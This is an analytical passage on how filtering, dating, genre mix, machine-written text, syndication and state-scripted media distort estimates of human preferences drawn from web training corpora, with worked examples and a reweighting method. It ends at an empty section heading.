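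### What the filters remove

Outsiders can study the filtering step best, because they can run the same filters on pages whose authors they know something about. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) did this in *AboutMe* with 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl that had an "about" page in English. They took that page and one other random page from each site, then tested whether filters would keep the random page.

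Each site first had to be classified as belonging to a person or an organisation. Some web addresses indicate which, since "about-me" suggests a person and "about-us" an organisation. For the rest, a classifier used pronouns and personal names, with an F1 of 89.2 out of 100. Three quarters of the sites belonged to organisations, which have no obvious place in a count of people's views.

On individuals' pages, a small language model identified the roles people claimed for themselves, as in "I am a designer and mother". It had an F1 of 0.898 and found at least one role on 78 percent of the pages. Creative and media work was the most common field. Lucy and colleagues used another program to identify the places named on each site's "about" page, then assigned the site to the country that came up most often. They estimated that these labels were 91.0 percent accurate. The method found a country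 for 63 percent of sites, compared with the roughly 10 percent that web addresses alone would have located. Most of the located sites were in the United States or the United Kingdom.

Lucy and colleagues then ran ten filters from earlier language models and corpora, one at a time. For the nine that score each page, they simulated mild filtering, which removes roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, and strict filtering, which for most of these filters keeps only the top tenth. The Gopher rules only accept or reject a page. The table gives the role that lost the largest share of its pages under mild filtering and the role that kept the largest share under strict filtering.

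| What the filter checks | Used for | Lost most | Kept most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | GPT-3 | Home inspector (33%) | Correspondent |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | The Pile | Home inspector (31%) | Game developer |
| Similarity to pages that Wikipedia cites | LLaMA | Quilter (25%) | Correspondent |
| Similarity to Wikipedia (classifier) | Part of GPT-3's and PaLM's mix | Wedding planner (21%) | Laureate |
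| Similarity to Wikipedia (word prediction) | CCNet | Jewelry designer (17%) | Law clerk |
| Length, repetition and symbols (Gopher rules) | Gopher, RefinedWeb | Jewelry designer (42%) | Counsellor |
| English (fastText) | LLaMA, RefinedWeb | Lighting designer (19%) | Christian |
| English (CLD2) | The Pile | Laureate (13%) | Content strategist |
| English (CLD3) | Multilingual C4 | Lighting designer (24%) | Counsellor |
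| English (langdetect) | C4 | Production designer (11%) | Witch |

Subject matter explains most of this. Property websites don't read like Wikipedia, and designers' pages are often mostly pictures. But the classifiers also gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. Organisations did worse than individuals, although Lucy and colleagues had expected them to do better because they have paid editors. The Gopher rules removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'.

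Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. The Gopher rules removed 31 percent of pages from Eastern Asia, 30 percent from Southern Asia and 26 percent from Northern Europe. CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Many of the Eastern Asian sites sell equipment and consist largely of product specifications, which explains part of the gap, but for the language detectors the gap remained after controlling for topic. Some detectors mistake English text full of foreign names for another language, and many of the pages are in two languages. A country's wealth made no significant difference.

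The ratio of 2.4 has little effect under mild use, because CLD2 removed only about 5 percent of all pages. If it removed 4 percent from Northern Europe and 9.6 percent from Eastern Asia, a page from Eastern Asia would still be 94 percent as likely to survive as one from Northern Europe. That difference is small compared with the hundredfold gaps between languages. Strict use distorts the corpus more. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top tenth of pages as scored by a filter like GPT-3's, 38 percent of correspondents' pages survived. Developers do select this strictly, as in Ai2's example of repeating the top-scoring documents. They also apply several filters in a row, whereas Lucy and colleagues tested each one alone.

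*AboutMe* contains no labels for people's views, so it gives the inclusion probabilities in the bias formula but not the covariance. A few of the roles are close to views, though. One filter used fastText, which is meant only to recognise English, and kept the tenth of pages scored as most clearly English. It preserved 32 percent of the pages by people who called themselves Christian, which would have roughly tripled their share of the text.

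## Periods and kinds of writing

When and why a text was written both affect what it reveals about the writer's preferences. A crawl from this year contains views that their writers gave up long ago. Someone selling a flat may praise its car-free street in the listing but complain about the same street on a forum.

### Three dates

Three dates matter for a page that states a view: when someone wrote the page, when a crawler copied it, and when someone held the view.

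| Text | Written | Crawled | View held |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident's post in favour of closing the high street | 2019 | Several times, most recently in 2026 | Until 2023, when a new bus route changed her mind |
| A pensioner's memoir of campaigning for a bypass | 2015 | 2024 | 1968 |
| An editorial in a digitised newspaper | 1885 | 2024 | 1885, by people now dead |

Only the crawl date is always on record. It sets the latest date at which someone could have written the text, but not the earliest. The date of writing shows when the writer endorsed a view, but they may have dropped it since. An estimate of what people want today therefore also requires knowing how long the writer held the view, which a page can rarely show. The dates matter less for what a model learns, because an old page trains it as much as a new one.

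Most web pages don't say when they were written. In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study of Common Crawl, only about 10 to 15 percent of pages had a publication date in their code. One substitute is the date when the Internet Archive first saved a page's address. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, used this method on a sample of a million addresses. It estimated that 92 percent of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, the year of the crawl, with a long tail of older ones. The Archive had only about 65 percent of C4's addresses, and it sometimes first saves a page months after its creation. Owners also rewrite pages, so the text can be newer than the first saved copy.

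*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) assigned dates to samples of 10,000 documents from several corpora. Most of the text in RedPajama and OSCAR, two collections built largely from Common Crawl, was less than five years old in September 2023. Other corpora had more text from the early 2010s or earlier, and two collections of research papers included some from before the internet.

### How old pages return in new crawls

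Crawlers revisit many of the same sites and pages. Paris and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Common Crawl's archives from 2020 to 2025 and estimated that about 40 percent of domains form a stable core, which every crawl captures, while the rest come and go. A stable site can publish new pages, but page addresses recur too. *CCAligned* (2019) combined 68 crawls containing 169.4 billion documents and found only about 29.6 billion distinct addresses, so each appeared between five and six times on average. In the May 2019 crawl, 825 million of 2.65 billion addresses (31 percent) were new to Common Crawl, according to *Privacy at Scale* (2020). In October 2026 the share was 38 percent.

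Deduplication keeps one copy of an unchanged page, but the date on that copy can be misleading. *RedPajama* (2024) worked from the newest crawl to the oldest, so it counted a page found in two crawls as part of the newer one. Under that rule, the resident's 2019 post would be dated 2026 in the corpus.

A training corpus can contain several versions of a page that has changed. *Dated Data* (2024) traced this in Wikipedia, whose articles have a public edit history. A crawl from 2023 contained versions of articles going back to 2016. RedPajama also included an official copy of Wikipedia from 2023, yet more than 80 percent of its Wikipedia documents were older versions. A model trained on it was best at predicting the mid-2019 versions of the articles. If editors removed a slanted paragraph in 2020, such a model may have been trained on the slanted version several times and the corrected one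 once.

### Common Corpus and the printed past

Digitised old books have little weight in most web corpora, and Olmo 3's final mixture has no separate share for them. By contrast, *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) includes only text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, which excludes most of the web.

| Part of Common Corpus | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Books and newspapers out of copyright | 886 billion | 44% |
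| Government, legal and financial documents | 407 billion | 20% |
| Computer code | 283 billion | 14% |
| Scientific papers | 281 billion | 14% |
| Wikipedia, video transcripts and question-and-answer sites | 73 billion | 4% |
| Facts from Wikidata | 68 billion | 3% |

Many of the books and newspapers date from the 18th and 19th centuries. American newspapers published between 1690 and 1963 supply 199 billion tokens, nearly three times as many as the web sources. Copyright law largely determines which periods are included. Works by authors outside the United States usually qualify only if the author died at least 70 years ago. For many works with no identifiable author, Langlais and colleagues kept only those published before 1884. Books from the later 20th century must therefore be scarce.

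Old text can dominate an estimate even when it is a minority of the corpus, because people stop arguing about questions they consider settled. For example, suppose that 100 in every 100,000 old documents take a side on women's right to vote, 40 of them in favour, while only one in 100,000 modern documents takes a side, also in favour. In a corpus with equal numbers of old and modern documents, measured support is 41 out of 101, or about 41 percent, even though nearly everyone alive today is in favour.

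Cleaning also changed the historical texts. Many of them contain language that is harmful by modern standards, so Langlais and colleagues built a classifier to filter it out. As a result, the corpus probably understates how common some prejudices were in print. They also used a language model to repair scanning errors, but on badly damaged passages it can rewrite the text instead of restoring it, which makes the wording partly modern. Common Corpus does record the year of creation where it is known, so an analyst can estimate each period's preferences separately.

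### What each kind of writing brings out

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a web corpus each kind of writing makes up. They sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl pages into 24 formats, after rule-based filtering and deduplication. To do this, they trained a small classifier on labels from a large language model. The large model was confident about roughly four fifths of the pages, and the classifier agreed with it on 92 percent of those.

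The shares below are from Wettig and colleagues. The other two columns are inferences from why people write each kind of text.

| Kind of writing | Share | Tends to bring out | Tends to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | Convictions and enthusiasms, often with reasons | Views that would embarrass the writer |
| Product pages | 11.5% | What sellers think buyers want | Drawbacks, and the seller's own opinion |
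| News articles | 9.0% | Disputes, and the demands of organised groups | Contentment, and the reporter's opinion |
| Comments and forums | 8.3% | Grievances and strong feelings | Mild or satisfied views |
| Essays, editorials and memoirs | 6.6% | Positions that professional writers argue for | The views of people with no platform |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | Assumptions about what is worth knowing | The editors' own opinions |
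| Fiction, poems and lyrics | 1.9% | What writers admire and fear in people | Stances on actual policies |
| User reviews | 1.9% | Everyday tastes, such as for quiet or low prices | Values unrelated to the purchase |

Most of the remaining third consists of lists of links, tutorials, organisations' announcements and other practical text.

Different kinds of writing reveal different preferences about car-free streets. An estate agent advertises a flat on "a peaceful, traffic-free street, with parking for two cars". The agent may have no opinion about the closure, but expects buyers to want a quiet street and cars of their own, and loses money if that is wrong. On a forum for complaints about the council, people from the same street describe missed deliveries and a longer walk to the bus. These are drawbacks that the advertisement leaves out, but the thread makes opposition look almost universal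 because neighbours who enjoy the quiet have no reason to visit the forum. An encyclopedia article on pedestrian zones reports that traders feared for their sales and cites research on what happened next. The article is neutral, but its editors show some of their own preferences by giving trade and air quality a section each and leaving out the pleasure of driving into town.

A stance classifier would probably label the advertisement as support, the thread as opposition and the article as neutral, so the mix of genres can determine the result. Suppose that 90 percent of the product-page text that takes a side on car-free streets favours them, compared with 20 percent of such forum text, and that both genres take a side equally often. Combined support would then be 61 percent at the shares in the table.

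Quality filters change those shares. Wettig and colleagues tested one called DCLM-fastText, which favours text resembling a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations. It cut product pages to 2.8 percent of the corpus and raised comments and forums to 12.4 percent. In the example, estimated support would drop to 33 percent even though no one's opinion had changed. FineWeb-Edu's filter for educational text raised encyclopedia-style articles to 15.2 percent and cut user reviews to 0.2 percent. An analyst can guard against these effects by estimating preferences in each genre separately before combining the results.

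Developers may also choose a training mixture based on test scores, as Olmo 3's developers did. *Register Always Matters* (2025) trained separate models on different registers, the linguists' term for kinds of writing suited to particular situations. The model trained on opinion writing ranked fourth in accuracy, ahead of the models trained on narrative or informational description. A developer who selected text by such scores would give opinion writing more weight, even if few people held the opinions in it.

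A genre's share of the corpus also doesn't determine its influence on the model. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that estimated how much 5.68 million documents from Dolma 3 shaped Olmo 3's answers on four tests. The model's answers to questions about everyday social situations relied unusually heavily on categories such as literature, social life and question-and-answer threads. When the researchers made the model unlearn the most influential literature documents, its score on that test fell further than when it unlearned random literature documents. However, the test measures how well a model understands people, and a model can learn from a novel how a cruel man would act without coming to favour cruelty.

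### Machine-written text

Language models write some or all of the text on a growing share of the web. Three recent studies measured this share, and all of them counted pages that a language model substantially edited as well as pages it wrote. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used Internet Archive data to study newly published websites. The Pew study (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls and corrected for errors made by the AI-text detectors.

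| Text measured | Share machine-written or edited | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New websites, mid-2025 | 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
| English pages in the July 2026 crawl | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release | 35% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| Pages in all languages, August 2026 crawl | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages only in English, August 2026 crawl | 33% | Visokay and colleagues |

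The increase is uneven across sites. Visokay and colleagues put the machine-written share at 29.5 percent on .com sites and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov sites. The share was 27.5 percent on sites with the fewest important links to them and 11.6 percent on those with the most. The growth rates they report imply an overall share of about 11 percent in January 2025. Olmo 3's newest web text dates from about then, so its corpus should contain much less machine-written text than one built today.

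The Pew figures also give a rough age for a current crawl. If 35 percent of newer pages are machine-written, and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of older ones, then an overall share of 10 percent implies that about a quarter of the pages date from after November 2022. This estimate is fragile because pages with dates are not typical of the web. If Visokay and colleagues are right about English, at least a third of the English pages must be new or newly edited.

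The gap between 10 and 33 percent is surprising because both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, a small language model trained to classify text using labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-written text. Visokay and colleagues also used Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity, since models tend to choose likely words. Binoculars divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how badly one model predicts the words another model would choose at each point in the same text, so that an unusual subject does not by itself make a text look human.

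Both methods make mistakes. Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on crawls from before 2022, when hardly any web text came from language models. They set Open Pangram to flag 1 percent of human text in a test set, but it flagged 4.5 percent of the old English pages and 28.5 percent of pages in English and another language. The errors clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates caused them. The detector also missed 28 percent of AI-written texts on an English test and 64 percent on a test in other languages. A commercial detector from the same company flagged only 2 of 20,100 old pages. Paraphrasing makes AI-written text harder to detect. When *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) ran a model's text through a tool that makes text sound more human, three of the better detectors caught between 52 and 71 percent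 of it.

Missed pages explain only a little of the gap. Correcting the Pew figure for a 1 percent false positive rate and a 28 percent miss rate raises it from 10 to about 13 percent. To reach 33 percent, the detector would have to miss more than 70 percent of the machine-written pages. That is possible, since the two teams used different cutoffs for flagging a page. They also prepared the text differently, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The upward trend is therefore much better established than the level.

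Machine-written text weakens the inference from text to human preference because its stance may come from the model. Let *h* be support for a position in human-written documents, *g* support in machine-written ones, and *a* the machine-written share of the documents that take a side. Then

measured support = (1 − *a*) × *h* + *a* × *g*

If a third of the documents are machine-written, and 70 percent of those favour closing the street compared with 40 percent of the human-written ones, measured support is 50 percent. A new model that favours closure 70 percent of the time would then be 20 points from the corpus average, which understates its 30-point distance from the human-written text. One person can add to this distortion by using a language model to publish a thousand pages in an afternoon, all of which may carry that model's leanings.

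People who would count machine-written text can reply that humans still ask for it, edit it and decide to publish it. Visokay and colleagues say that an institution implicitly endorses the conventions of the machine-written text it publishes. If the resident had asked an assistant to write the case for closing the street, then read and posted the result, readers could fairly have held her responsible for the argument, because she would have endorsed it by posting it, even if the assistant chose the words.

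This reply works well for the claim she asked for, but less well for anything the model added. The assistant might have added a paragraph urging respect for the shopkeepers, which she left in because it did no harm. If thousands of other users did the same, the corpus would seem to show a widespread human value that came from one model's tendencies. The reply also depends on somebody having read the page before publishing it. The less-linked sites that account for 79 percent of the growth mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, some of whom may have barely read what they published.

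Deleting every flagged page would create a new bias, because Open Pangram wrongly flags more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages. A safer check is to repeat the estimate on crawls from before 2022, whose dates guarantee that nearly all the text is human-written. But that estimate would leave out opinions people have formed since then, and it would still count the resident as a supporter of the closure.

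## Copied and institutional text

Human-written text can also misrepresent how many people hold a view, because one text may appear on hundreds of pages. The volume of a view is the amount of text that states it. Its holders are the people who believe it. Counting by document,

volume = holders × original texts per holder × copies per text

An analyst can measure the volume of text in a corpus, but the same volume could come from thousands of people who each wrote once or from one press office that distributes its releases widely.

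Several common practices can make a view appear in a corpus more or less often than the number of people who hold it would suggest. In syndication, a news agency writes one report and its customers all run it. Companies and campaigns send out press releases hoping others will copy them, and a short-staffed local news site may publish one almost unchanged. Organisations, which owned three quarters of the websites in *AboutMe*, also publish statements of values that a committee approved but that no employee necessarily believes. Governments fund state media, and in some countries they can also tell other outlets what to print.

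Suppose the shopkeepers' association, which has 200 members, issues a press release against closing the high street. Forty web pages reprint it in full, and another 20 quote a few paragraphs among other material. Twenty residents each write their own post in favour of the closure.

| Counting rule | For closure | Against | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page counts | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Full copies count once | 20 | 21 | 49% |
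| Each original text counts once | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Each resident and each member counts once | 20 | 200 | 9% |

Developers remove duplicates to train better models at lower cost, but for an analyst, removing duplicates also determines how much weight each text gets. Counting each original text once corrects for copying, but it gives an association of 200 members the same weight as one resident. The method in the last row comes closest to counting the people who hold a preference, but it needs a membership figure from outside the corpus and assumes that every member agrees with the press release.

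### What duplicate removal leaves behind

Removing duplicates works best on full copies, but even full copies remain if the developer compares text only within parts of the corpus. FineWeb's developers removed copies within each Common Crawl release but not between releases, because models trained on text deduplicated across all releases performed worse. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured the effect on state media. They extracted 118 million articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and 58 million remained when they kept only the latest copy from each web address. English articles fell from 79 million to 21 million, so each English article's address had appeared almost four times on average. Articles in other languages fell only from 39 million to 37 million.

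Repeated copies of articles from the same address added almost no new content. Among 3,000 articles with repeated addresses, 59 percent of the copies were identical and the rest differed slightly in headers, footers or layout. Keeping the copies gives extra weight to pages that stay online for years, which probably favours institutions over people whose blogs go offline.

Partial copies are harder to remove than full ones. Software that detects near-copies usually compares whole pages, so it misses a page that quotes three paragraphs of a press release among other material. Comparing wording also won't catch a reporter's paraphrase of the release. An analyst could group pages by argument instead, but that would merge people who reached the same view independently. For example, two residents who both want a street closed for their children's safety should be counted separately, even if their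 posts are very similar.

### Official wording on Chinese web pages

The most detailed evidence on partial copies comes from China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that trace government wording from a training corpus to the answers of commercial models. The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus that its developers had built from Common Crawl and already deduplicated.

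They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains about 531,000 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Chinese leader Xi Jinping's political thought.

The comparison used sequences of five consecutive words. If no sequence repeats within a document, the similarity of two documents is

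shared sequences / √(sequences in the first × sequences in the second)

Waight and colleagues counted a pair of texts as a match if it scored 0.2 or above. An article with 500 sequences and a web page with 2,000 reach that score if they share 200, which takes a copied run of about 200 words, or a tenth of the page. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86 percent involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

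About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched state-coordinated text. When Waight and colleagues matched Chinese Wikipedia's text in the same way, they found it in 0.13 percent of documents, about a twelfth as many. The state-coordinated matches are roughly 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that ratio overstates the state's relative share because it includes copies of state-coordinated text and excludes copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites.

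The matches are concentrated in the documents most relevant to estimating political views. Between 3 and 24 percent of documents naming particular leaders or political institutions matched, while the rate for documents about football or the weather was close to the overall 1.64 percent. If 24 percent of the documents that take a side on a leader repeat official praise and the rest split evenly, measured support would be 62 percent. If 1.64 percent repeat it, measured support would be 51 percent.

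Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, compared with 8 percent of all Chinese documents. The lists of domains were incomplete, so the true figures may be higher. But the ten domains with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matches were not full reprints, and many came from pages that combined unrelated material. Brandon Stewart, a co-author of the paper, calls the process recirculation in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), with the same phrases passing through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary pages.

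An analyst who deleted every government and news site would therefore leave most of this text in the corpus. The manufacturer's page is also poor evidence of anyone's opinion, since somebody there may admire the government or may have pasted in an official paragraph because it was free and safe.

### From the corpus to the answers

The contents of commercial training corpora are secret, so in the second study Waight and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised the official text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a continuation as memorised if the number of character changes needed to correct it was less than 40 percent of its length.

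The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the official phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary ones. Although official language is formulaic, the official phrases should have been harder to guess, because only 6 percent of their openings had a single possible continuation in CulturaX, compared with 44 percent of the ordinary openings. The completion rates don't measure how much official text a model trained on, because the researchers chose the phrases most likely to be memorised. Messing, a co-author of the paper, reports that newer models complete the phrases at substantially higher rates.

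For the third study, the team gave Llama 2, an open-weight model with little Chinese in its original training, further pretraining on one of three collections:

| Added text | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| News that the government scripted | The text under test |
| Other news from state-controlled media, similar in topic, year and length | The effect of Chinese news in general |
| Ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, without state-coordinated text | The effect of Chinese text in general |

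Each model then received the same post-training, almost entirely in English, and answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 model without the added text. The model further trained on 6,400 examples of scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so the added text totalled at most about 3.3 million tokens.

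All three collections made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. The original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The model trained on other state-controlled news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news described China as a democracy. The effect carried over most strongly to questions in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. A repeat with Llama 3.1 gave similar results.

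If commercial models learned from the same material, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. To test this in the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which language each was originally in. On questions about China, they chose the answer originally given in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time. On other questions, they did so 52.8 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

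On a similar set of questions, a language model judged the Chinese answer kinder in 73 percent of comparisons for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o, 69 percent for Claude Sonnet and 88 percent for Claude Opus. The gap was wider in the larger model from each company. A tiny difference in tone counts as much as a large one in these percentages.

Researchers write tidier questions than the public does, so the fifth study used 952 real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Most came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the rest came from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

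The sixth study widened the scope from China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its national language. This concentration makes it more likely that text in the language reflects that country's media. The team asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in both English and the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was the more favorable one. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between languages, or the English answer tended to be more favorable.

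### What else could explain the pattern

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, and base their conclusion on all six together. The most obvious alternative is that people who write in Chinese are more favourable to China, whether or not the state scripts what they write. Ordinary web pages made Llama 2 somewhat more favourable, which fits this explanation. But scripted news moved it further than other state-controlled news on similar topics, so the scripts seem to have an effect of their own.

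State influence also affects the ordinary pages. Censors remove criticism, so the remaining text leans towards the government even if nobody dictated it. The experiment cannot separate sincere approval from the effect of silencing critics, which is the most important distinction for estimating human preferences.

Models may also tailor their answers to the asker's likely nationality, but that alone should make answers in Swedish kinder to Sweden too, and the freest countries showed no such tendency. Nor do national languages simply produce more favorable answers in general, since questions about the United States did not show the same relationship with press freedom. The cross-country result is still a correlation. Free media compete for readers partly with bad news, so some of the gap could come from critical reporting in free countries rather than scripted praise elsewhere.

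The effect may not be the same size in commercial models as in Llama 2. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted news after all its other pretraining, and later text tends to have more influence. Post-training in Chinese instead of English reduced the effect. The main commercial tests used models from 2023 and 2024, although the team repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with newer models and reports similar results. No study compared a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state-coordinated text.

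A model can describe a government's institutions in flattering terms and still reject that government's false claims. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines.

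### State outlets in 136 countries

Unlike Waight and colleagues, who traced wording, Li and colleagues traced publishers. They found the web addresses of the outlets in State Media Monitor, a database that rates how much control governments have over media, and extracted every matching page from the two FineWeb corpora. The resulting 118 million articles cover 136 countries and 114 languages. The outlets range from Russia's RT to the BBC, which the database classes as editorially independent, so an article's inclusion does not mean that a government dictated it.

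State outlets supply only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the English pages in each crawl. The share of these pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last and steepest part of the rise, from late 2024, to independent outlets blocking crawlers. They applied to every year the 2025 ratings, in which the US government's overseas broadcasters had just moved from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent.

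In languages with little web text, state outlets can supply much more of it:

| Language | Pages from state outlets | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The database does not rate every outlet in some languages, so the remaining pages are not necessarily independent. The Chinese figure is an eighth of the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different corpora and definitions, but much of the gap probably comes from recirculation, since counting an outlet's own pages misses every copy that appears elsewhere.

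The dataset also shows that the number of articles expressing a view is a poor measure of how many people hold it. Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian state media, and their English articles included about 216,000 from Russian outlets and 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. That is a ratio of 53 to 1, although Russia has only about four times as many people as Ukraine. On most topics concerning Crimea, Russian outlets supplied at least 95 percent of the factual statements in English. An analyst who treated those articles as a sample of opinion would conclude that almost everyone thinks Crimea "rejoined" Russia.

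### Removing scripted text or keeping it

An estimate of people's preferences should not count each copy of a scripted text as another person's view. If a government orders sixty newspapers to print an article, the sixty copies are evidence of one decision by the government. The same rule should apply to text scripted by companies and campaigns. Removing government scripts while keeping every corporate press release would replace a bias toward governments with a bias toward companies.

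Deleting whole pages is too crude, however, because the writer of a page that matches official wording may be endorsing, reporting or rebutting it. It is better to set aside the copied passage and classify whatever the page's own writer added. If nothing remains, the page should count towards the volume of text expressing a preference but not towards the number of people who hold it.

Some people who republish a text do agree with it. If a text has *c* copies, including the original, and a share *q* of those who republished it agree, a reasonable weight is

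1 + *q* × (*c* − 1)

Setting *q* to 0 counts each original once, and setting it to 1 counts every copy. If a tenth of the 59 pages that reused the shopkeepers' press release did so out of agreement, the release has a weight of 6.9 and support for closure is 74 percent. An analyst could estimate *q* by reading a sample of the pages, though many won't show why their publishers reused the text. Support ranges from 25 to 95 percent depending on *q*, so analysts should report the value they assume.

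Removing scripts also does not restore the posts that censors deleted, and it can make a popular view look rare. State media persuade some of their audience to hold a view sincerely. If those people seldom write about it because the newspapers already do, deleting the newspapers' text removes most of the visible evidence of what they think. A survey would be a better source, provided people feel safe answering it.

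Scripted text should stay in an estimate of what a model could have inherited, because that estimate measures exposure. So should every copy that remained after the developer removed duplicates. Li and colleagues follow the same reasoning, using all 118 million articles in their dataset to describe what models train on and the 58 million unique ones as a collection to search.

Even a correct count of exposure may understate institutions' influence. Waight and colleagues expect that influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, words its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare online and used mostly in one country. They found signs of the same mechanism in a smaller study of public health advice on vaccination schedules. Health ministries also repeat their advice in fixed wording, and few people would want a model to ignore that advice.

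## Reweighting the corpus toward a human population

Pollsters also work with samples that don't resemble the population, and they usually correct them by giving more weight to the groups that answered too rarely. An analyst could treat a corpus the same way, in four steps:

1. Infer which group each author belongs to, for example by age, education or country.
2. Estimate support for a position among the authors in each group.
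3. Average those figures, weighting each group by its share of the population.
4. Compare the results with surveys, on questions where good surveys exist.

The analyst has to choose a target population before weighting the corpus. An English corpus could represent all English speakers, everyone online or all living adults, and each choice requires different weights. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), a study of hate speech datasets built from Twitter, compares each dataset with three populations: Twitter users who speak the language, social media users who speak it, and everyone who speaks it. Weighting to the wrong population can add bias. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed only people who use AI, and notes that weighting them to match all adults would have made the sample resemble non-users more.

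### A worked example

Suppose graduates (group A) write 80 percent of the documents that take a side on a policy, and 70 percent of their documents support it. Everyone else (group B) writes the other 20 percent, of which 40 percent are supportive. For simplicity, each author writes one document. The raw share of support is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

But graduates make up only 40 percent of the population. With population shares as weights, the estimate is

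0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%

Now suppose a representative survey finds that only 30 percent of all the people in group B support the policy. If the graduates who wrote are typical of graduates, true support is

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%

The raw figure was therefore 18 points too high. Reweighting removed the 12 points that arose because the corpus had a different mix of groups than the population. The other 6 remain because the people in group B who wrote about the policy like it more than those who didn't, a difference that can't be detected from the corpus.

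Reweighting can make an estimate worse. If the survey had found 70 percent support in group B, the true population figure would have been 70 percent, and the raw estimate of 64 percent would have been closer to it than the reweighted 52 percent.

These figures also assume that the analyst knows who wrote what. Suppose a classifier assigns 10 percent of each group's documents to the other group. Out of 100 documents, it would sort them like this:

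| Label | Written by A | Written by B | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 2 | 69% |
| B | 8 | 18 | 49% |

The estimate rises from 52 back up to 57 percent. Labelling errors distort the smaller group's estimate most, since almost a third of the documents labelled B come from graduates. If the analyst knows the error rates from a hand-checked sample, and the errors are unrelated to the authors' views, the analyst can recover the original 70 and 40 percent by solving two equations.

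However, errors are often related to views. Suppose the classifier has learned that graduates tend to support the policy, so the eight graduates it mislabels all oppose the policy and the two people it mislabels from group B both support it. Support is then 78 percent in the documents labelled A and 23 percent in those labelled B, and the estimate falls to 45 percent, which is close to the true 46 percent only by accident. The error rate is still 10 percent, but the estimate has moved in the opposite direction.

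### From two groups to thousands

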